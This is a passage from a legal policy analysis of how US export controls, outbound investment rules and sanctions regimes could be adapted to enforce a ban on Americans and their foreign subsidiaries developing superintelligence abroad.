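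The American may need approval even if the work uses only public facts. This matters for AI because engineers carry much of their know-how in their heads, and labs have published many of the basic methods. A rule that controlled only secret documents or model files would not cover an experienced researcher who arrived in London with neither.

The rules as written would affect the engineer only if the London lab worked on listed military items. An American who helped a British company build a weapon's guidance system could need State Department approval, while one who trained a general-purpose model for scientists would not.

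The president might be able to change that by adding superintelligent systems, or the training of them, to the Munitions List. Congress has barred courts from reviewing such a designation. An American's help with a listed system would then be a defense service, which the State Department could refuse to permit. Nobody has tried this with general-purpose AI, which is an awkward fit because the statute concerns defense and a lab may be building a product for offices and hospitals. A lawyer for the engineer would argue that the president had used a power over weapons to control an entire civilian industry.

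Recent changes also make these rules harder to apply in Britain. In 2023, Congress provided for exemptions that allow some defence trade with Britain and Australia without individual licences. In 2025, it also removed requirements to notify Congress of exempt transfers, according to the U.S. Code's amendment notes. If the president listed superintelligence, the State Department would have to exclude it from the British exemption. Otherwise, approved companies in London might still be able to receive American help.

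### What section 744.6 forbids

The Export Administration Regulations have a broader rule for US persons, a term that includes citizens, permanent residents and certain protected individuals, such as refugees, according to Learn Export Compliance's *Update on Restrictions on U.S. Persons Activities Under the Biden Administration*.

Most export rules apply to a product or technology, but section 744.6 restricts the activities of US persons and can apply even when no American product or technology changes hands. The 2011 version, *Restrictions on certain activities of U.S. persons* in the Code of Federal Regulations, opened with exports of items for nuclear explosives and missiles. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Don't Forget Expansion Under US Export Controls of Restrictions on US Persons* explains that the Commerce Department spelled out what it meant by "support" for forbidden projects in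 March 2021.

The current version, in the eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"*, requires a US person to get a licence before supporting any of the following:

- nuclear explosive devices, except in a list of exempt countries
- missiles in certain listed countries
- chemical or biological weapons anywhere in the world
- whole plants for making chemical weapons ingredients, outside a group of countries with their own controls
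- military intelligence in China, Russia and several other countries

Support can mean shipping an item from one foreign country to another, moving it within a country, or arranging for someone else to do either. It also includes "performing any contract, service, or employment" that the person knows "may assist or benefit" one of the listed uses. Financing and negotiating also count. An American programmer employed by a foreign missile project could therefore break the rule without shipping anything.

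The engineer in London needs a licence under this list only if the work is linked to one of its subjects. If the lab took a contract to analyse intercepted messages for Chinese military intelligence, and the engineer knew it, they would need a licence to work on it even while in Britain. Commerce would presume that it should refuse the application.

### How Commerce extended the rule to chip work

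Commerce can also notify US persons, individually or through a public notice, that other activities need a licence because they could support a listed use. In October 2022, it used this power to restrict American help with advanced chip production in China. Some Americans then left Chinese chip firms.

The regulation restricts certain chip work on the grounds that it "could involve" support for weapons of mass destruction, since advanced chips can power the computers that weapons designers use. It does not add chips to the list of weapons. A US person now needs a licence to deliver, service or authorise the delivery of certain equipment, software or technology for advanced chip plants, even if none of it is American. The rule covers companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo.

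Commerce made this extension narrower than the weapons rule. It omitted the broad wording on employment, and it exempted clerical staff and people who only carry out someone else's decision to approve a shipment. An American accountant at a Chinese chip company would not need a licence just for keeping the books.

It later added an exclusion for individual Americans who work for companies headquartered in the United States or in listed friendly countries, unless a company from China or another embargoed country owns most of the employer. Britain is on the list, so an American who services chip equipment for a British firm needs no licence under the chip rule, even at a Chinese plant. British export law governs the firm instead. An American doing the same job for an Abu Dhabi company would need a licence because the United Arab Emirates is not on the list. A freelancer may therefore need a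 licence for one client but not for another.

That exclusion would seriously undermine a superintelligence ban. The chip rule was meant to stop China from acquiring a capability, and the US government could rely to some extent on friendly governments to help. Supporters of a ban would be worried about the London lab's own research, so copying the exclusion would exempt the engineer they most wanted to reach.

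### The 2025 guidance on training AI models

On 13 May 2025, the Commerce Department applied similar reasoning directly to AI. In its *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the department's export controls, warned that a US person may need a licence to provide any service or do any job that may help train an AI model for a company headquartered in China or another embargoed country.

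The warning applies only if the American knows both that the work may help to train a model for such a company and that the model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Americans can't avoid the rule by deliberately ignoring warning signs.

Where the company is headquartered matters more than where the American works. An American in London who knowingly helped to train a model for China's military intelligence service could need a licence even if every computer was in Britain. The same engineer could train a far more powerful model for a British lab's own use without a licence, because no company from an embargoed country would be involved. The guidance is the nearest thing to an existing American rule on AI labour abroad, but it depends on who will use the model and doesn't limit the model's capabilities.

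Commerce's AI warning has less legal weight than a regulation. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* points out that the documents Commerce released in May 2025 are guidance, which explains how officials read existing rules. The eCFR's August 2026 text of section 744.6 had not changed since January 2025, so Commerce had not made the warning a separate prohibition there.

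Relying on the Commerce Department alone would be risky, because a new administration can drop the department's rules without a vote in Congress. In January 2025, Commerce issued a broad rule on AI exports that included controls on model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Under a new administration, it dropped the rule that May, according to Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*.

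### Whether superintelligence fits the export statute

The Commerce Department can regulate US persons abroad only as far as Congress allows. The U.S. Code's *Authority of the President* lists six subjects on which the president must control the activities of US persons "wherever located". Congress added "security" services to the sixth in December 2022, and an April 2026 printing lists the same six.

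| Subject in the statute | How it would apply to a superintelligence project |
| --- | --- |
| Nuclear explosive devices | Only if the work may support such a device |
| Missiles | Only if the work may support a missile |
| Chemical or biological weapons | Only if the work may support such a weapon |
| Whole plants for chemical weapons ingredients | Almost never |
| Foreign maritime nuclear projects | Almost never |
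| Foreign military, security or intelligence services | Work for those services, but not a private lab's own research |

Under the military and security category, Commerce could write a rule for Americans who build advanced AI for Britain's armed forces or intelligence agencies, although its present rule does not list Britain. The new rule would not cover the engineer's lab while the lab is developing a commercial system. An investment by the British government would not by itself make the lab a security service.

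More ambitiously, the Commerce Department could use the existing ban on supporting biological weapons, which applies worldwide, including in Britain. It could argue that a superintelligence might help someone design a pathogen, so any American who trains one "may support" a biological weapon. It could then inform US persons that very large training runs need a licence, much as it did for chip work.

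The wording gives this argument some support. A neighbouring section of the U.S. Code requires licences for activities that "may support" weapons work. It introduces its list of weapons with "include", which can leave room for items Congress did not mention. Commerce has already used similar reasoning to link chips to weapons.

Still, it's a weak basis for a ban. The main list of six subjects does not use "include" and refers to "specific" devices, weapons and services. The U.S. Code's *Statement of policy* also refers to "specific activities" of Americans. A court would probably expect any unlisted item to resemble the others. A general-purpose model is also less closely linked to a weapon than the wording suggests, because almost any powerful tool may help a weapons designer in some way. Commerce must deny a licence when the work would make a "material contribution" to a listed weapon,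 but it might have no evidence of that before the lab had built the system.

Congress gave the president a separate power over emerging technologies, under which the Commerce Department can require licences to export or transfer them, according to the U.S. Code. A licence requirement could stop the engineer from taking a controlled training method from California to London. It would be much less useful against a method the engineer invented after arriving, using British equipment and colleagues.

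Both sections already contain the words "wherever located", so Congress could settle the matter by adding superintelligence to the subjects they cover. The amendment would need a definition of superintelligence and some new enforcement staff.

### Wording for a superintelligence ban

A drafter could build a strong rule by taking the offence from the smallpox law and the description of forbidden help from section 744.6. The rule might bar any US person, wherever located, from performing any contract, service or employment that the person knows may assist the development of a superintelligence. An American engineer could not escape it by quitting an American company, leaving all its files behind and working only on British computers.

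Congress could use both "national" and "US person", applying the crime to nationals and the permit requirement to all US persons. Neither rule would bind someone who gave up citizenship and had no other American status, except for work done before then.

The phrase "may assist" would need limits, because otherwise the ban could cover an American cleaner or payroll clerk at a London lab. The clerical exemption in the chip rule offers a starting point, though it should not cover executives who approve a forbidden training run.

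Research is harder to regulate. The chip rule excludes published information and technology that arises from fundamental research, which broadly means work whose results the researchers intend to publish. A superintelligence ban that copied this exclusion in full could let a lab exempt dangerous work from the ban by planning to publish it. But if Congress dropped the exclusion, an American mathematician in Oxford might need a lawyer before publishing a paper on learning algorithms. Congress could instead exempt papers and lectures but still require permission to run or directly assist an experiment above the compute threshold.

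The nuclear rules could serve as a model for regulating AI work that the ban doesn't cover. A general authorisation could cover ordinary AI work in Britain, while large training runs in any country would need specific approval. Congress could then forbid the agency to approve a superintelligence. An American engineer could still take most jobs in London, but not one on a team trying to build a superintelligence.

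## Laws that restrict American investment abroad

American law can reach the Delaware fund more easily than the engineer in London, because American courts can order the fund to pay a fine or sell its shares. The Treasury's outbound investment rule, in effect since 2 January 2025, relies on that power to limit American investment in foreign AI. The rule classifies many AI systems by how much computing was used to train them, applies to Americans wherever they are, and holds American owners responsible for some deals by their foreign companies.

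A superintelligence ban could use all of those features. But the rule applies only to investments with a Chinese connection. The fund could not buy shares in a leading private lab in Shanghai, though it could invest any amount in an equally advanced lab in Abu Dhabi.

### How the rule began

In 2018, Congress considered restricting American investment abroad while it was strengthening the committee that screens foreign purchases of American companies. After pressure from business, lawmakers weakened or dropped the proposed restrictions and tightened export controls instead, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* (2026).

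President Biden later acted without a new statute. In August 2023, Executive Order 14105 declared a national emergency under IEEPA over efforts by "countries of concern" to develop sensitive technologies. The order named only China, including Hong Kong and Macau. The U.S. Treasury issued the final regulation, *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024), in November 2024. It is Part 850 of title 31 of the Code of Federal Regulations and covers AI, semiconductors and quantum technology.

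Part 850 prohibits some deals and allows others if the investor notifies Treasury within 30 days of completion. Officials do not review deals in advance, so investors must work out for themselves which rule applies. They can ask Treasury to exempt a deal on national interest grounds.

Treasury aimed the rule at investments likely to bring a company "both capital and intangible benefits", as the Congressional Research Service notes. Intangible benefits include management advice and introductions to customers or other investors. This is why the rule has several exceptions that would make little sense in a ban meant to cut off a lab's money.

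### Who must comply and which deals count

Part 850 (U.S. Treasury, 2024) uses the usual definition of a US person, which includes a foreign company's American subsidiary. But the law firm Foley Hoag explains that the foreign parent does not become a US person by owning such a subsidiary or employing staff in America.

The rule covers six kinds of transaction:

- buying shares, or a right to acquire shares later
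- converting such a right into shares
- lending on terms that resemble ownership, such as a share of the profits or a board seat
- buying, leasing or building operations in China that will do the listed kinds of work
- entering a joint venture with a Chinese partner, wherever the venture is located
- taking a limited-partner stake in a foreign fund that the investor knows is likely to invest in Chinese technology, if the fund then does so (a limited partner supplies money but does not run the fund)

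A cloud company that gave a Chinese lab computing credits instead of cash in return for shares would be buying equity, as the fund would.

The company receiving the investment must be a "covered foreign person". A company qualifies if it does one of the listed kinds of work and either has its headquarters or principal place of business in China or was formed under Chinese law. A company elsewhere counts as Chinese if Chinese citizens, companies or government bodies together hold at least half of its shares, votes or voting power on its board. A company with a stake in a Chinese AI developer can also be a covered foreign person if more than half of its revenue, profit or spending comes through that stake.

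### The thresholds for AI

An American may not make a covered investment in a Chinese company that develops an AI system in any of these groups:

- systems trained with more than 10^25 operations
- systems trained with more than 10^24 operations, mainly on biological sequence data such as genomes
- systems of any size that are designed exclusively, or that the company intends, for military use, government intelligence or mass surveillance

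An investor must notify Treasury if the system falls outside those groups but took more than 10^23 operations to train. Notice is also required for a system of any size if the company designed it for military, intelligence or mass-surveillance purposes, or intends it for cybersecurity, digital forensics, penetration testing (trial attacks to find security flaws) or controlling robots. A deal that would otherwise only need notice is prohibited if the company is on certain government blacklists, including the Commerce Department's Entity List.

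These thresholds still applied in late 2026. Treasury has proposed dropping them, but the existing rule stays in force until Treasury finalizes the new one, according to Wiley's *Treasury’s Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions* (2026). The upper threshold matches the level at which the Sanders-Casar bill would pause development, although Treasury counts integer operations as well as floating-point ones.

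The rule defines "develop" to include design research and substantial changes to someone else's model. A company that fine-tunes a purchased model only for its own internal use is generally not considered to be developing one, unless that use is sensitive, such as surveillance.

The wording is less clear for a start-up that has raised money for its first large training run but has not begun it. Part 850 refers to a company that "develops" a system that "is trained" above the threshold. The joint venture clause adds the words "plans to engage", but the clause on buying shares does not. A superintelligence ban would need those words for every kind of investment, because a lab may raise a very large sum in its first funding round, as Ineffable Intelligence did.

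Another gap arises because investors must judge a company by the facts on the day of the deal. If the fund bought shares in a small Shanghai lab that later trained a model with more than 10^25 operations, the fund could keep its shares but could not join the next funding round. Hawley's S. 321 would close this gap for the companies it covers, because it would ban holding an interest as well as buying one.

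### What the rule leaves alone

Americans may buy shares that trade publicly anywhere in the world, even in a company that develops AI for the Chinese military, unless another law forbids it. They may also buy US-registered mutual funds and index funds that hold such shares. In December 2025, Treasury added seven answers about public securities and the new statute to its published guidance, according to McDermott Will & Schulte's *New guidance on OISP’s publicly traded securities exception and the COINS Act* (2026).

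A bank can also help a Chinese company sell its shares to the public. Sidley's *Global Arbitration, Trade and Advocacy Update* (2026) explains that underwriting a share offering is not a covered transaction unless the bank acquires an equity or similar interest in the process.

Limited partners have two exceptions. One covers commitments of up to $2 million to a fund. The other has no size limit, but the fund must promise in a binding contract not to use the investor's money for a restricted deal. An American pension fund could therefore put $500 million into a London venture fund that backed Shanghai labs with other investors' money.

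The exceptions for public securities, limited partners and derivatives do not apply if an investor gets more influence than minority shareholders normally have. That limit suits a rule about intangible benefits such as advice, which small shareholders in public companies seldom give. A superintelligence ban would have a different purpose, and a lab can spend a passive investor's money on computing as easily as an active investor's, at least when it is selling new shares.

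Other exceptions cover:

- a buyout of every Chinese owner, if the company no longer counts as a covered foreign person afterwards
- payments between an American parent and a subsidiary it controls, to maintain listed work that the subsidiary was already doing before 2 January 2025
- money that an investor had committed under a binding agreement before that date
- shares or options that an employee receives as pay

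The last of these would let an American engineer at a Shanghai lab accept shares in the lab, although the export rules on US persons might still restrict the engineer's work.

Treasury may also exempt types of deals involving another country if that country is addressing similar risks. A superintelligence ban could include the same exception for countries with a comparable ban.

### Foreign companies that Americans control

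The rule imposes duties on American owners rather than directly regulating foreign companies. A US person must take "all reasonable steps" to prevent a foreign entity they control from making a deal that an American would be barred from making, and must notify Treasury if the entity makes a deal that an American would have to report. If the London subsidiary of a California AI company bought a stake in a leading Shanghai lab, Treasury would ask what the California company had done to stop it.

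A parent can have broken this duty only if it failed to take reasonable steps. Treasury looks at whether it:

- signed a compliance agreement with the subsidiary
- used its votes as a shareholder
- trained staff and required internal reports
- kept written controls and audited them

A host state is less likely to resent this approach than a law that binds the foreign company itself. But a parent company with good procedures might escape punishment even if the deal went through.

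Control usually means holding more than half of the votes in a company or on its board. If an American company owns 60 percent of a London company that owns 60 percent of a Zurich one, it controls both, because a controlled company's whole stake counts as its parent's. If the American company does not control the London company, the rule multiplies the percentages. For example, an American company with 50 percent of a London company that owns 80 percent of a Zurich one is treated as holding 40 percent of the Zurich company. If it also owns 20 percent directly, its total is 60 percent and it controls the Zurich company.

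Control of a fund depends on who manages its money. A fund's general partner and its investment adviser each count as its parent. The managers of the Delaware fund therefore could not escape the rule by setting up a second fund in the Cayman Islands and advising it from New York, even if all its investors were foreign.

### Americans who run foreign funds

An American who works for a foreign fund that no American controls can also break the rule. Part 850 forbids US persons to "knowingly direct" a foreign company or fund's deal if they know the deal would be prohibited for an American. The ban applies to officers, directors and others who use executive authority to order or approve the deal, alone or as part of a group. An American partner at a British-owned fund in London could not vote to buy a stake in a leading Shanghai lab. An American junior analyst at the fund could probably research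 the lab, since the ban covers only people with the power to make decisions or take a substantial part in them.

The partner can avoid liability by recusal, which means taking no part in the negotiations, any work on the deal's documents, or the approval process, including recommendations. The fund's British partners may then go ahead with the deal.

This exception keeps the rule from controlling a foreign fund's money merely because an American works there. The Shanghai lab loses the partner's help but can still receive the fund's money. Under a superintelligence ban, a similar exception would let an American chief executive in London sit out the decision while British colleagues approved a forbidden project. Congress might accept that for a partner at a fund with hundreds of investments but not for the head of an AI lab, whose main job is to direct the research.

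### What investors must find out

Most of these duties depend on what the investor knows. An investor "knows" a fact if they are aware of it, are aware that it is highly probable, or have reason to know it. Treasury assumes that investors have made a "reasonable and diligent inquiry", so a fund cannot avoid the rule by never asking how a lab trained its models. Officials consider the questions the fund asked, the contractual assurances it sought, the databases it checked and any warning signs it ignored.

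A lab's refusal to answer an investor's questions can itself be a warning sign. That would help under a superintelligence ban, because labs often keep the size of their training runs secret, and an investor who could not get a figure would have a strong reason not to invest.

An investor who learns after completing a deal that it met the rule's tests all along has 30 days to tell Treasury. Even if the investor reports it, officials can find that the investor should have known at the time of the deal.

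### Penalties and forced sales

Treasury can impose a civil penalty of up to $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the deal, whichever is greater. Anyone who wilfully breaks the rule faces a fine of up to $1 million, and an individual can also go to prison for up to 20 years. Investors who promptly report their own violations may get more lenient treatment.

Treasury can also cancel a prohibited deal or force the investor to sell. This threatens the Delaware fund but would not necessarily hurt the lab. If the lab had issued new shares to the fund, it would keep the money even after the fund was forced to sell those shares to another investor, perhaps in Singapore or Riyadh. Preventing the investment would therefore matter much more to a ban than undoing it.

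### The COINS Act

On 18 December 2025, Congress gave the programme its own statute, the COINS Act, as part of the annual defence bill. The law firm Steptoe says the act was largely intended to ensure that the programme no longer rested entirely on an executive order. The act leaves many details to Treasury. Its provisions will lapse after seven years, around the end of 2032, unless Congress renews them.

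The act extends the programme from China to Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia. It also covers Venezuela, but only while the Maduro regime governs the country, according to Orrick's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Treasury Oversight of U.S. Outbound Investments* (2025). The act adds supercomputing, other high-performance computing and hypersonic systems to the list of technologies.

The COINS Act changes which deals the programme covers. Entities "subject to the direction or control" of certain Chinese persons can now fall under it even if Chinese investors own less than half. Clifford Chance's *The Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act* (2025) notes that the act also drops the test based on revenue and other financial measures. Americans who direct a foreign fund's notifiable deal will have duties too, whereas Part 850 applies only to those who direct a prohibited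 one. However, the act exempts investments below a minimum size that Treasury must set.

None of this took effect at once. Congress gave Treasury 450 days, until 13 March 2027, to issue new regulations.

### Treasury's October 2026 proposal

The U.S. Treasury published its draft *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026) on 22 October and invited comments until 7 December. The draft would replace Part 850 with a new Part 851 for future deals. It lists China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia as countries of concern but leaves out Venezuela.

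The largest change for AI would be the removal of the training thresholds. Americans could not make a covered investment in a company linked to one of those countries if the company developed any AI system at all. Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* attributes the change to rapid progress, which has made it hard to distinguish advanced models from ordinary ones using any single benchmark.

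The draft could cause confusion because it calls AI systems "super intelligence systems", after President Trump's preferred name for the technology. Rhodium Group reads the definition as including agent software, industrial robots, self-driving vehicles and drones. On that reading, a delivery drone would be a "super intelligence system", though it would not be a superintelligence in the sense of the Sanders-Casar bill. Congress would have to define "superintelligence" carefully in any ban so that courts did not borrow Treasury's meaning.

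The draft covers deals of at least $50,000 and still excludes stock purchases (Wiseman and Tang, *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments*, Associated Press, 2026). It would also count the place where a company does most of its business as a principal place of business, even if its formal headquarters were elsewhere. Rhodium thinks this change is a response to Manus, a Chinese AI start-up that moved to Singapore.

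### Staff and money

Treasury's Office of Global Transactions runs the programme, according to ExecutiveGov's *Treasury Dept Finalizes Outbound Investment Security Program*. Congress authorised up to $150 million to carry out the act, but this is only a ceiling on what Congress may later provide. Skadden's *US Treasury’s ‘Reverse CFIUS’ Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified* (2026) reported that Treasury had requested less than $10 million and authority to hire seven more civilians.

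In the programme's first 21 months, the U.S. Treasury received about 100 notifications from venture capital firms, asset managers, investment banks and individuals. Officials also monitored deals that might have been prohibited or that investors had failed to report.

An investor who drops a prohibited deal has nothing to report, so the number of notifications does not measure how well the rule works. It does suggest that the workload is modest, but the programme covers only one country and three technologies. A worldwide ban would require Treasury to monitor American investments around the world, including in Britain, France, Japan and the Gulf, and seven extra staff would be far too few.

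### The same fund in Shanghai and Abu Dhabi

Suppose the Delaware fund wants to buy 10 percent of a private lab in Shanghai for $300 million. The fund is a US person, the purchase is a covered transaction, and the lab is headquartered in a country of concern. The lab's models determine what the fund may do. The table applies if the lab is not on any blacklist and has no customers or plans that would trigger the tests for military and other sensitive uses.

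| The Shanghai lab's largest model | Rule in force in late 2026 | October 2026 proposal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A customer service chatbot, 5 × 10^22 operations | No restriction | Prohibited |
| A general language model, 5 × 10^24 operations | Notice to Treasury | Prohibited |
| A model trained mainly on genomes, 5 × 10^24 operations | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| A general language model, 3 × 10^25 operations | Prohibited | Prohibited |

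If the lab were instead in Abu Dhabi, with Emirati owners and managers, the fund could make the same purchase in all four cases, under either version of the rule, without notifying Treasury. It could do so even if the lab announced that it was building a superintelligence and expected to succeed within a year.

The current rule would cover the Abu Dhabi lab if Chinese investors owned half of it, or if the fund and a Chinese company set it up as a joint venture. The proposal would also cover the lab if a contract let a Chinese citizen or company direct its management.

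Treasury probably could not fix this by itself, because Congress wrote the list of countries into the act. Congress did let Treasury add technologies to the programme, and Treasury has used that power to propose adding biotechnology, according to *Treasury Proposes Rule to Implement COINS Act Outbound Investment Curbs* (2026), a copy of the department's press release.

A president might instead declare a new emergency under IEEPA, as Biden did in 2023. But IEEPA requires a threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad, and many of the leading AI labs are American, so a statute would be safer.

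### Turning it into a worldwide rule

Congress could keep most of Part 850 and change which investments it covers. A worldwide rule would forbid US persons to invest in any foreign company that they know is developing or plans to develop a superintelligence. The company's nationality would no longer matter. The duties on American parent companies and executives could stay, as could the rules on knowledge.

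The change would make compliance harder. An investor can usually find out quickly whether a company is Chinese, and if it isn't, the current rule requires no further checks for most deals. Under a worldwide rule, the investor would have to ask every AI company about its research plans and training runs. Jason Chipman, a partner at the law firm WilmerHale, told Wiseman and Tang that even the October proposal "will require more substantial compliance programs".

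Congress also could not copy the proposal's flat ban on AI investment. WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026) describes a ban on investing in a covered company that develops any AI system, whatever the system's size or purpose. If that ban applied worldwide, it would stop an American from investing in a French company that develops a translation app.

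A worldwide rule would therefore need a training threshold or a capability test, even though Treasury wants to abandon thresholds for China. Part 850 requires officials to review its thresholds periodically. A ban could require the same reviews, so that officials could lower the training threshold as training techniques improved.

### What controls on capital miss

A lab does not need American investors if it can pay for research from its own revenue. The London subsidiary of a California company might earn enough from selling AI services to fund a large training run. Paying its staff and electricity bills would not be a covered transaction, so even a worldwide version of Part 850 would not stop the run. Congress would need a separate rule requiring the parent to control its subsidiary's research.

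The rule also doesn't stop foreign investors from replacing American ones. An Emirati fund with no American managers could buy the stake that the Delaware fund gave up. The Congressional Research Service reports that some American business groups support Treasury's targeted approach but fear that foreign firms will take their place in China. Determining whether this has happened would require investment data.

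American companies can also help a lab without investing in it. If the Abu Dhabi lab rented the computing power to train a model from an American cloud company at the normal price, the cloud company would acquire no shares. Part 850 would not cover an ordinary bank loan either, even if the lab spent it all on chips, because the rule covers only loans with features of ownership. Congress could easily add loans, as Hawley's bill does, but export controls or a separate law on cloud companies would be a better way to regulate computing services.

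A restriction on American investment could slow a foreign lab that depended on American venture capital, but it would do little to one funded by rich customers or a government. It would be most useful against start-ups, which usually have no profits to spend and value a well-known American investor's contacts as well as its money.

### Sector rules and company lists

H.R. 760, one of several rival bills, would instead have told Treasury to name the companies that Americans may not fund. Opponents of a new investment programme made the related argument that sanctions and export controls could already deal with the risks, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024).

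A list is much simpler for investors. The fund could look up a lab's name instead of asking about its training runs. The government could also impose tougher restrictions on a few named companies than on a whole sector, including a ban on buying their public shares. Training the most advanced models takes enormous amounts of computing, so fairly few labs are near the frontier, and officials could probably name most of them.

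But a government must identify a company before it can list it. A new lab could raise its first billion dollars before officials had gathered enough evidence, and the founders of a listed lab could move their staff to a new, unlisted company. A sector rule covers a new lab from its first day, as long as the investor knows or should know what the lab does. Listing would also target an ally more directly, because naming a British lab in which the British government had invested would start a dispute with Britain that a general rule might avoid.

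American law already combines the two methods. Part 850 prohibits deals that would otherwise only require notification if the company is on a blacklist, and the October proposal would add the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies to the blacklists it uses. The COINS Act also authorises sanctions on particular Chinese companies with significant operations in defence or surveillance technology, as the law firm Latham & Watkins explains.

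A superintelligence ban would work best with an activity-based rule and a public list of covered labs. The COINS Act lets Treasury publish a database of covered companies but does not require one. Under a ban, Congress could make the list compulsory and presume that investors know about any lab on it, so they could not claim ignorance. Investors would still have to investigate labs that were not on the list.

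## Laws that reach foreign subsidiaries of American companies

If the London subsidiary of a California AI company pays for a training run out of its own revenue, investment rules will not stop it. Most American laws do not bind the subsidiary directly either, because it is a British company. Congress and federal agencies have dealt with this gap in four ways:

- The Cuba sanctions apply to the subsidiary itself.
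- The Iran sanctions forbid the subsidiary's conduct and make the American parent pay for violations.
- The antiboycott rules cover foreign companies that an American company controls "in fact".
- Bans on "facilitation" leave the subsidiary alone but forbid Americans to help it.

A superintelligence ban could copy any of these formulas. The London lab would have to stop under the Cuba or Iran wording, but under a facilitation ban its British staff could carry on as long as they had no American help.

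### Why the London company is not a US person

eCFR's *Iranian Transactions and Sanctions Regulations* follows the usual definition of a US person, which covers a California company's London branch but not a subsidiary formed under English law. Incorporating a company in Britain is quick and cheap, so a ban that covered only US persons would give California companies an obvious way to avoid it.

US rules that reach foreign subsidiaries are unusual. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) runs dozens of sanctions programmes. OFAC's *Introduction to the Office of Foreign Assets Control* (2026) gives the Cuba, Iran and North Korea programmes as examples of those that cover some foreign companies under American ownership or control.

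### Cuba: the subsidiary must obey

The Cuba sanctions bind every "person subject to the jurisdiction of the United States". The eCFR's definition, *Person subject to the jurisdiction of the United States*, includes any organisation, "wherever organized or doing business", that American citizens, residents or organisations own or control. An American company's British subsidiary therefore breaks American law itself if it does forbidden business with Cuba. Thompson describes a $140,400 penalty against an American design firm and its British subsidiary, which had worked on a Cuban hotel.

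The definition does not set a percentage for ownership or explain what control means. It also does not mention indirect ownership, but OFAC counts it. In *OFAC Case No. CU 2016 334368 1*, OFAC treated a Chinese company as subject to US jurisdiction because an American owned it through a company in the British Virgin Islands. A California company could not remove its London lab from US jurisdiction by placing a Dutch holding company between them.

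To comply with a ban written this way, the London subsidiary would have to stop the forbidden work or get a licence. The definition gives its California parent no separate duty to supervise it. But the ban would also bind the parent, which therefore could not order the work or pay for it.

This formula is the simplest to draft but the most likely to anger Britain. Readers cannot tell from the regulation's text whether Britain would let the company comply. European governments have resisted similar claims, notably in the Siberian pipeline dispute of 1982, and some have passed blocking statutes.

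### Iran: the parent pays

Until October 2012, an American company's foreign subsidiary could do a good deal of business with Iran that its parent could not. Pillsbury's *US Companies Now Can Be Liable for Actions of Subsidiaries* reported that an order by President Obama that month extended most of the US sanctions rules on Iran to foreign subsidiaries for the first time. Congress had required this in section 218 of the Iran Threat Reduction and Syria Human Rights Act.

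The resulting rule, section 560.215, forbids a foreign company that a US person owns or controls to "knowingly" do business with Iran that a US person could not do. Having reason to know is enough. A US person owns or controls the company if they meet any one of three tests:

- They hold at least 50 percent of its equity, by votes or value.
- They hold a majority of the seats on its board.
- They otherwise control its actions, policies or personnel decisions.

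The statute, published by govinfo as *Liability of parent companies for violations of sanctions by foreign subsidiaries*, sets the equity test at "more than 50 percent", so an equal joint venture between a California company and a British partner would meet the regulation's equity test but not the statute's. A superintelligence ban should use the same figure in its statute and regulations, so that a company could not argue that the agency had exceeded its authority.

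If the subsidiary breaks the Iran rule, Treasury can impose a civil penalty on the American owner. The rule also forbids the subsidiary's conduct, so the subsidiary may be liable too. The parent's liability for its subsidiary is only civil, but anyone who wilfully breaks the sanctions can go to prison for up to 20 years. Section 218 has no exception for a parent that tried to prevent the violation, so on paper it is stricter than the outbound investment rule, which requires a parent to take "all reasonable steps". Title VII, the federal law on job discrimination, also holds American employers responsible for discrimination by foreign companies they control.

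The maximum civil penalty is $377,700 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. This formula suits sales to Iran, which have a price. If a London subsidiary trained a model on its own computers, there might be no transaction to value, and $377,700 would hardly deter a company that spends billions on research. A drafter could base the penalty on the cost of the training run or the whole group's revenue, and would also have to forbid "training" or "development" instead of "transactions".

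### What officials expect of a parent

A warning from head office is not enough to ensure that a foreign subsidiary complies. OFAC (2026) describes a settlement with Rice Lake Weighing Systems, a Wisconsin scale manufacturer with an Italian subsidiary. In 2018, Rice Lake sent the subsidiary's general manager an email in English that quoted the regulations and said sales to Iran were now forbidden, but it did not translate or explain the rules. The Italian company stopped selling directly to Iran but kept selling to a distributor in the United Arab Emirates, knowing that the goods would go on to Iran. Its staff apparently did not understand that indirect sales were also illegal.

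OFAC said a parent should give clear guidance and regular training to all relevant staff, not just managers, and take account of local language and business customs. It also recommended central monitoring, testing and audits.

For the London lab, this would mean explaining the ban to the people who design and start training runs. They would need to know how to count the computing used across several smaller runs, and whether they could pay a contractor in Singapore to finish a model. The parent company in California would also need its own record of what the lab's computers were doing, since it could not rely on the lab's managers to report a violation they did not recognise.

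### Antiboycott rules: control in fact

American law forbids companies to join certain foreign boycotts, most famously the Arab League's boycott of Israel. The rules appear in *Restrictive Trade Practices or Boycotts*, from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Unlike the usual definition of a US person, the one in these rules includes a foreign subsidiary that an American company controls in fact, so the subsidiary itself is liable for violations.

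Control in fact means the ability to set the subsidiary's general policies or run its daily operations. BIS presumes that an American company has this control if it:

- holds more than half of the voting shares
- holds at least 25 percent, and nobody else holds as much
- runs the subsidiary under an exclusive management contract
- has its own directors in most of the seats on the subsidiary's board
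- can appoint most of the subsidiary's directors
- can appoint its chief operating officer

The company can rebut the presumption with evidence that someone else is in charge. The antiboycott rules also require the controlling owner to be an organisation, so they would not count the London lab as a US person if an American founder personally owned 51 percent of it. The Cuba and Iran formulas would still cover the lab.

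The rules are also unusual in exempting Americans who live abroad and work for a foreign employer, unless that employer is itself a US person. An American engineer at a British-owned lab would be exempt, but one at the California company's London subsidiary would not.

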